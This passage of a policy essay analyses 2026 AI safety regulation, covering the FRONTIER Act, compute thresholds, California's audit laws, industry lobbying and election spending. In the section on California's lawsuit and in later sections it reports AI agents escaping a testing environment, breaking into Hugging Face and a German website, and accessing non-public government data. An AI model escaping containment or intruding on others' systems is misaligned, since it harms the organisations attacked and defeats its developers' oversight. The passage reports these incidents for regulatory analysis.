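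Most of these duties concern what developers disclose and how they manage risk. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's criteria for catastrophic risk include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either. The government could stop a model regardless of where the chips were or who owned them, as long as it could enforce the order against the developer.

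The standard that outside assessors would apply is weaker than it sounds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk reduction as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a good deal of risk by promising cures for several diseases, and the assessor would have to weigh the benefits against the risk even though nobody can measure either well.

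According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill was still in committee in September 2026, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a bill combining several AI measures.

### Market access and its limits

A company has reason to obey a foreign law if leaving the market would cost it more than complying. If a developer earns a profit of $2 billion a year in the EU, and the EU's safety tests cost it $200 million, it will run the tests. A country where it earns $30 million could not get the same tests by threatening to exclude it.

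Safety testing rules in one jurisdiction can spread to others because a developer can test a model once and use the results everywhere. Building a separate, untested model for the rest of the world would often cost more than selling the tested one. Rules on use don't spread as easily, since a provider can block a feature in one country and leave it on elsewhere.

Even a single country can make an AI company change its product, as Italy did in 2023. Its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data. These changes concerned privacy and cost OpenAI far less than delaying a model would have.

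Companies can also avoid a law by keeping their products out of the places it covers. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that could handle images from the EU, because it found European regulation unpredictable. The EU lost access to the models, and Meta did not change how it built them. A government that cares mainly about harm to its own citizens might accept that outcome, but keeping a model out of the country gives little protection against a cyberattack launched with it from abroad.

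A company's home government may also object. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Owning little compute weakens a regulator here, because European companies need American chips and the US government can use those chips to bargain over European law. The threat partly supports the materialist account, although it came from a state using its legal control over exports.

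The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026 and had held it for less than four months by late November. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Experience with the EU's Digital Markets Act suggests that penalties will take time. The largest technology companies had to comply with that law from March 2024, and the Commission imposed its first fines under it, on Apple and Meta, in April 2025.

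Before then, the main evidence is what companies did voluntarily. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show that they were following the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act. The signatures suggest that most leading developers thought the European market was worth accepting these rules for, but signing is a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a profitable model because the Commission asks for it.

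American states face similar pressure from Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts. The FRONTIER Act would be harder for states to resist, because Congress can override state law. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The June draft of the wider package would have blocked state laws on AI development for only three years unless Congress renewed the block.

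Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to making the ban permanent. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written before he had studied the full bill, he warned that if the new Commerce Department official in charge of AI security had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could. This somewhat overstates the problem, because State Attorneys General who opted in could seek penalties themselves, and the duty to publish a framework would not depend on the official. But the outside assessments would depend on the official, who would license the assessors.

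### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits OpenAI made through the conduct, and court orders.

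The court orders sought in California's lawsuit against OpenAI matter most. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its business practices. A judge could in principle forbid a type of test until OpenAI had better safeguards, and OpenAI would have to obey whether it rented or owned its chips.

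Bonta's office also subpoenaed OpenAI for information. According to the complaint, the company told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A cloud provider that could see only power use and network traffic would have had trouble counting such incidents. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions despite the subpoena.

California sued OpenAI despite having a financial reason to hesitate. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But filing a suit costs the state little, and OpenAI can stay in California while it fights the case. A better test of whether the state's financial interests limit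 enforcement will come if a judge orders something expensive and the company threatens to move. Moving its headquarters probably wouldn't free it from Californian law while it still had customers there.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

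The FRONTIER Act would probably allow suits like this one, because it preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally. States could no longer write new rules on frontier safety, but they could still punish deception and nuisance after the fact.

### Why a few large developers are easier to supervise

One advantage of concentration for regulators is that they have fewer companies to oversee. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An agency with thirty specialists could assign several to each of six developers. If six hundred companies could build equally capable models, the same agency could do little more than read their reports.

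The compute threshold largely determines which developers the law covers. Doing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 38,000 H100s, which would cost about $205 million to rent at $2.50 an hour each. Hardly any university or start-up can spend that on one model, so most developers never have to work out whether the law applies to them.

Having so few developers makes independent auditing harder, though. The FRONTIER Act lets developers pay their own auditors, and an assessor with only five or six possible clients could lose much of its business by offending one. The bill requires assessors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, and it requires a yearly report to Congress on whether they remain so. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports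 that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, included outside audits, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the audits may return under the next governor.

### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

The sorting becomes less accurate as developers learn to train models with less computation. If training a model to have some capability takes C operations today, and that number falls by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t operations after t years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and converts each result into the number of H100s that could do the work in 90 days.

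| Years later | Operations if g = 3 | H100s | Operations if g = 6 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 38,000 | 10²⁶ | 38,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 12,700 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 180 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), the cost of renting it falls from $205 million to about $7.6 million after three years, even if chips get no cheaper. At g = 6, it falls to less than $1 million. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations only delays the point at which models with that capability fall below it. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the EU threshold after about two years at g = 3, or about 15 months at g = 6.

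Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the American thresholds of 10²⁶, although evaluators ranked it close to the best American models. Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would have crossed 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens, but developers of other large models have typically reported between 15 and 40 trillion.

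Falling hardware prices also create the opposite problem. As more companies become able to afford 10²⁶ operations, the law starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, the $205 million run costs about $75 million after three years. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, but raise it to cover only the leading developers.

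The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms when they set the thresholds, yet such improvements are the main reason to lower the compute threshold. The EU can raise or lower its threshold.

Zvi mentions a critic who feared that a hostile government would move the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to suppress open models. Officials could only raise the thresholds, so moving them could exempt developers from the law but not bring more under it.

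### Meek models

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage of large developers will shrink. It compares a leading developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from improvements in hardware and algorithms.

Their model measures ability by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They assume that the loss L depends on effective computation C as follows:

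L = 1070/C^0.155 + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much computation is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As the loss approaches this floor, each extra unit of computation reduces it by less. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, so the meek developer's effective computation grows by a factor of 3.9 a year. The leader also increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective computation grows by a factor of 14.

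With these numbers, the gap grows for 3.3 years, peaks at about 0.20, and then shrinks. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is then spending about 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern when they vary the assumptions, although the peak comes after about ten years if they use an older estimate of the returns to computation.

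Gundlach and colleagues also consider people who only want to run a model. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine a year, so a user with a fixed budget catches up much faster than a developer with a fixed budget. Prices give this some support, since the best models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The evidence on training is weaker because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. When Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

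Governments may have a "governance window", a period in which a few organisations have abilities that everyone will have later. During this period, regulators can focus on those organisations, which can learn to handle powerful models before the models spread. But the organisations can also use the time to accumulate power.

The convergence depends heavily on the assumption that returns to computation diminish towards a fixed limit. If they do, almost any two growing budgets eventually produce similar performance, however unequal the budgets are. Such a limit is plausible for predicting text that people have already written, but much less plausible for an agent that learns by attempting tasks, because a program that rewards success can keep training it past the human level. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are unsure whether their model applies to such training, which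 has become a large part of how developers build models.

A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in what a model can do. A model that gets each step of a task right 80% of the time completes a five-step task 33% of the time, compared with 17% for a model that gets each step right 70% of the time. A small advantage can also decide a contest, such as one between attackers and defenders of a computer network. K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but was well behind them at hacking. The chip shortage that DeepSeek's chief executive described also suggests that having more compute still gives some developers an advantage.

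None of this makes a fixed threshold work, because the decay calculation doesn't require anyone to catch up with the leader. If helping someone make a dangerous virus takes a certain level of ability, when a cheap model reaches that level matters much more than how far the best models have passed it. The calculation could be off, though, because some training improvements may work only in very large runs. If so, g would be lower for small developers than for large ones, and the window would stay open longer.

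### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing legal duties on the characteristics of the company instead of a count of computing operations. Its sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

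Their main argument is that training computation has become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also get better when they have more time to think, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

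What counts toward a compute threshold is also unclear. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a run that failed, or try a technique that does nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that there are several reasonable ways to count the computation in each case, and different states could choose different ones. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever kept them just below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, but its definition doesn't mention computation used to write training data.

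They add that some dangers don't come from any one model. For example, a developer might let a spy steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. A rule about models wouldn't cover either case, but a rule about the company could require it to screen staff and protect its secrets.

Companies could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms (between five and ten in the United States, by their estimate). The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 already count affiliates' money together.

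Both laws combine the two approaches, which narrows some gaps and creates others. A laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a frontier model before selling anything would avoid the heavier duties in SB 53 because it would have no revenue. It would also avoid those in the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover that laboratory. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations by a company as rich as Google would also fall under their proposal but would not, by itself, fall under either law.

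The proposal would not cover small developers. After three years of progress at g = 3, a company could train today's 10²⁶-operation model for less than 1% of the $1 billion that would bring it under the law. Someone who downloads K3 and trains away its refusals would spend even less. The law also could not control weights that a large company has already released, even if it covered everything else the company does.

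Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this and admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict rules on who may possess a model could threaten personal liberty, and might fail without cooperation between countries. They argue that the largest developers would still need supervision, because new dangers would appear there first. That seems right, and it is a good reason to regulate companies during the window, though such regulation gives much less protection once the window has closed for a particular ability.

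### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer and few chips, and their markets are too small for them to impose expensive rules alone, but they have more leverage if they act together. If ten countries each offer a developer $30 million in annual profit, no single country can make it pay for tests that cost $200 million. If all ten require the same tests as a condition of entry, the developer would give up $300 million by refusing. Pooling markets in this way is much of what the EU already does for its smaller members.

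Smaller governments can also use the information that larger governments obtain. Once a developer has published a safety framework to comply with SB 53, officials in Nairobi can read it as easily as officials in Sacramento, and they can refuse to buy the developer's products for government use if they dislike it. Confidential reports to regulators are harder to get. A country could ask for copies as a condition of public contracts, or through an agreement with the regulator that receives them.

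Some governments, such as those of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, can bargain with the chipmaking supplies their companies provide. But withholding those supplies would hurt the companies, and the United States already presses these governments over how to use their position. Countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia, could require operators to report very large training runs, but a developer could respond by renting elsewhere. Malaysia's supply of chips also now depends on American licences.

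Every country can punish people within its borders for what they do with AI, but enforcing its laws against a company abroad is harder. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia could investigate and demand an explanation, but it had no say in how OpenAI tested the models beforehand.

A government can protect against attacks without anyone's permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and a government can require its hospitals and power companies to fix known flaws, regardless of who built the model that found them. But the best tools for finding those flaws are likely to be frontier models, so countries without frontier developers would still depend on foreign companies for access.

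## How AI companies shaped US safety legislation in 2026

Companies covered by AI safety laws also try to influence what those laws require. The capture account predicts that the resulting rules will be close to what the companies asked for. The year 2026 is a good test of this because OpenAI published its policy preferences several times and changed its position on state laws. Political groups that AI companies, executives and investors helped to fund also spent more than $100 million on the November elections, on both sides of the regulation debate.

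### From the SB 1047 veto to OpenAI's change of position

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. AI companies had similarly been arguing that legislators should regulate particular uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone. Newsom may have got the idea from them, but the argument is reasonable and he could have reached it himself.

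State Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, left out the audits. OpenAI opposed it too, while Anthropic supported it. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month.

By June 2026 OpenAI wanted federal regulation, and its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that would build on the state laws. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could release them. In mid-July OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the safety laws in California,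 New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. Later that month OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposed amendment, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which is close to what OpenAI's agents had just done.

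On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports for the most advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked for evaluation "gates" before deployment, so the company may have become more willing to let a bad test result delay a release. OpenAI also backed four California bills, of which two were about auditors, one about biological threats and one about children's use of chatbots. It acknowledged that it had not endorsed some of them before, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind.

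Newsom signed the two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day. But the legislature had finished its session on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to change either bill's text. OpenAI may have influenced the bills earlier, or made it easier for Newsom to sign them, but the endorsement is not evidence of either.

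At the end of September, executives of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan under which the industry would largely regulate itself. OpenAI had also asked for binding rules that month, so Congress heard two different messages from the company. These don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can accept a voluntary arrangement while it waits for a law.

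### Audits that nobody has to buy

SB 813 sets the criteria California will use to designate independent verification organisations, private bodies with a state credential to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits in the state. A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

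Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that the independence rules bar auditors from taking a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

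However, neither law requires any developer to hire an auditor. A company that chooses to hire one may find it easier to limit its liability if its AI later does harm. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of stationing verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing an AI "kill switch" that the government could verify.

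The audits also depend on what the underlying law requires. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, so an auditor checking compliance would mostly check whether the company did what it had promised, and a company that promised little would pass easily. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said California can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Under these laws, outside auditors can assess companies, but industry still sets many of the standards they use.

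California's treatment of outside audits fits the capture account fairly well. Audits were required in the bill that Newsom vetoed, absent from the one he signed in 2025, and optional in 2026. But the industry didn't get everything it wanted. Newsom signed both auditing bills over the opposition of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, which objected that they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

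### How companies influence lawmakers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They gave the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Method | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
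| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives put their case at private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies supply the money and compute that researchers need | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Lawmakers defer to prominent executives and engineers | 7 |
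| Media capture | Companies pay for content, host events and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Donors reward or threaten politicians | 4 |

AI companies can set the legislative agenda without making any improper request. OpenAI's June blueprint gave Congress a ready-made plan, and a congressional aide who has to draft a bill quickly may well start from one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and severe-risk evaluations, depend on steps the blueprint doesn't state. Lawmakers who adopted it unchanged could therefore impose duties that nobody was yet able to carry out.

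Companies can also set the agenda by acting first. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy on the safeguards it would apply to more capable models, and experts told Wei and colleagues that such voluntary policies give regulators a starting point. SB 53 later required large developers to publish similar frameworks. A former congressional staffer suggested that companies favor such rules because they write the companies' existing practices into law, so these companies spend little to comply while competitors have to catch up.

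A legislature can't respond to an incident it has never heard of. On the day OpenAI asked for incident-reporting rules, The Business Times relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website that spring. Company officials had known about it for weeks and kept quiet. Mandatory reporting would reduce companies' information advantage over legislatures, provided that companies report honestly.

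Lawmakers also depend on companies to explain the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in industries that change fast, know far more than their regulators and have concentrated resources, and AI fits all three descriptions. Officials who know they don't understand the technology ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. The former staffer compared arguing with a company over technical details to arguing with the military about strategy, because the other side has all the statistics.

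People who change jobs take their contacts and knowledge with them. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This may have given the company a better hearing, but it does not show that Microsoft changed any law.

### Counting influence and measuring its effect

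The figure of 15 out of 17 for agenda-setting is a count of opinions. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also gave interviewees a list of methods, which may have prompted some answers. The agreement is still informative because several interviewees had worked in or around Congress and could describe what they saw. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy.

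Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both parts are hard to establish. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a law had failed.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of influence, drawn from earlier research and weekly discussions among seven experts. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from articles the researchers had been sharing among themselves. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, along with frequent claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

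The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Deciding what counted was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, they had identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. The list of mechanisms is also broad enough to include breaking copyright or privacy law, which may harm the public without changing any rule.

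Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has, and the interviews do not measure these either. Measuring the effect would require dated drafts of a bill, the companies' letters and meeting records from between the drafts, and evidence of what the bill's authors wanted beforehand. If a clause disappeared a week after a company objected to it, and the bill's author had defended it until then, the company's influence would be a good explanation.

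New York's RAISE Act is a promising case for studying companies' influence, because the legislature was due to revise it after the governor signed it. A researcher could compare the two versions with what companies asked for in the meantime. It would also help to compare states, if legislators in several of them introduced the same bill and companies lobbied against it in only some. Differences between the final laws would be better evidence of influence than a count of lobbyists, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of lobbying, because companies choose to lobby where they expect a bill to matter.

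### Election spending and the November midterms

Two rival networks tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, which supports light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter oversight. Its Public First Action group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

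NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them held safe seats and would have won without its help.

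Its most prominent success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in New York after it spent $8 million against him. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First had spent nearly twice as much, $15 million, supporting him, so it is hard to attribute his loss to money alone.

Both networks spent mostly on primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are unknown. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's riskier bets in November mostly failed. Groups linked to the network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator, but she lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees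 spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that two Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes decisive Democratic wins across the country, and Republicans such as Graham might have lost whatever voters thought of AI. The election shows that a few million dollars can't save a candidate from a national swing, but it tells us much less about what the same money does in a primary that gets little attention.

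Election results also would not show whether the spending frightened legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If she is right, the effect would be that some bills were never introduced, and only private records or candid former staff could reveal that.

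Safety legislation's best-known authors won House seats despite the spending. Public First helped elect both Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act, Wiener may vote on whether a later version overrides SB 53.

### Do safety rules keep competitors out?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler set out the oldest theory of regulatory capture, which is that established companies want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Rules have fixed costs, and a large company can spread them over more sales. If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.05% for one with $20 billion.

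The thresholds in the laws weaken this argument considerably. A start-up has no duties under SB 53 until it crosses the compute threshold, which takes about $205 million in rented chips. Adding $10 million raises that cost of entry by about 5%. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers don't apply to a business with billion-dollar training runs. The FRONTIER Act favours smaller companies even more, because it reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

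Companies using AI rules against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. In early 2024, an expert in one of those three interviews thought developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. OpenAI and Anthropic have since commercialised theirs, so that reason no longer applies to them.

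Some parts of the new laws favour large companies. Under SB 813, a voluntary audit may limit a developer's liability, but only if the developer can afford the audit. AB 1405's record-keeping rules could also burden small auditing firms, though that would protect large auditors more than large developers.

The best evidence for capture in the FRONTIER Act is that it would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. OpenAI complained about a patchwork of state laws in 2025. Leading the Future, which also opposes a patchwork, supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary, a month before he introduced the bill (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)). It praised him for having already shown leadership on AI, which suggests it was supporting a politician who agreed with it. A single national rule would also save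 small developers the cost of following many different ones.

The bill would also let the government block a release by emergency order, a power OpenAI had argued against in June. If that power remains in the final law, it will be evidence against the claim that OpenAI got the bill it wanted.

### Open models, chip controls and accusations of capture

American safety laws do little to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the competitors that probably worry them most, the Chinese companies that publish cheap models nearly as good as theirs. The best known of these models, Kimi K3, probably falls below the compute thresholds in the American laws. Restrictions on open models or on chip sales to China would protect OpenAI and Anthropic much more.

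The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI now supports tighter chip controls and that both companies have warned officials about Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because American developers began asking for a slower pace as Chinese models undercut their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel".

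Both critics accept that the companies are also sincerely worried. The companies' conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, and some exists for open models. Government testers, who had no model to sell, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The case for chip controls rests partly on military concerns that predate OpenAI's support.

People with money at stake also accuse others of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question whether such accusations are sincere when they seem to serve the accuser's interests, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example. The firm invests in AI companies and helps fund Leading the Future. If legislators treat every law that a large developer supports as a plot against start-ups, they can dismiss almost any safety bill, and unregulated companies profit from that too. Investors who oppose rules therefore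 warrant as much suspicion as developers who ask for them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It describes a greater risk from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who could all press a central AI regulator to protect their jobs from automation. AI developers aren't the only ones who could capture a regulator, but technology companies' past behaviour is weak evidence about an industry with new companies and much higher stakes.

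### Sincere and self-interested support

In a story economists tell about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. Both groups supported the same law, so evidence of their motives has to come from somewhere other than its text.

| Evidence | If support is sincere | If it is self-interested |
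|---|---|---|
| Duties the company asks for | Some cost it more than they cost its competitors | It already meets most of them |
| Timing | It held the view before it could profit from it | It changed its view after a scandal or a new competitor |
| Private lobbying | It matches the public position | It is weaker than the public position |
| Reaction when lawmakers toughen the bill | It keeps supporting the bill | It withdraws or asks for exceptions |

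OpenAI's record is mixed. It proposed a monitoring duty for SB 53 that would apply to the kind of failure it had just had, so it probably wasn't asking for something it already did well. But it made the proposal after a scandal and while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it needed to look responsible. Its own explanation, that AI had become much more capable, fits the timing equally well. Its president has been one of the largest donors to a network that opposes state AI laws, although he gave his own money and reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

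Anthropic supported SB 53 when OpenAI did not, and it has paid about $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules. Spending that much suggests its support is sincere, but Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer and would gain if customers or the law valued care more. Both companies' private positions could be very informative, because Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. However, outsiders seldom see the letters in which companies state those positions.

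The most useful test of whether AI companies sincerely want binding rules may come when Congress decides on the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. A company that wants such rules should accept a regulator that can delay its products, at least in an emergency. Motives matter less once a law is in force, but they help predict whether a company will support the regulator or try to weaken the rules as officials work out the details.

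### Public experts, independent money and private auditors

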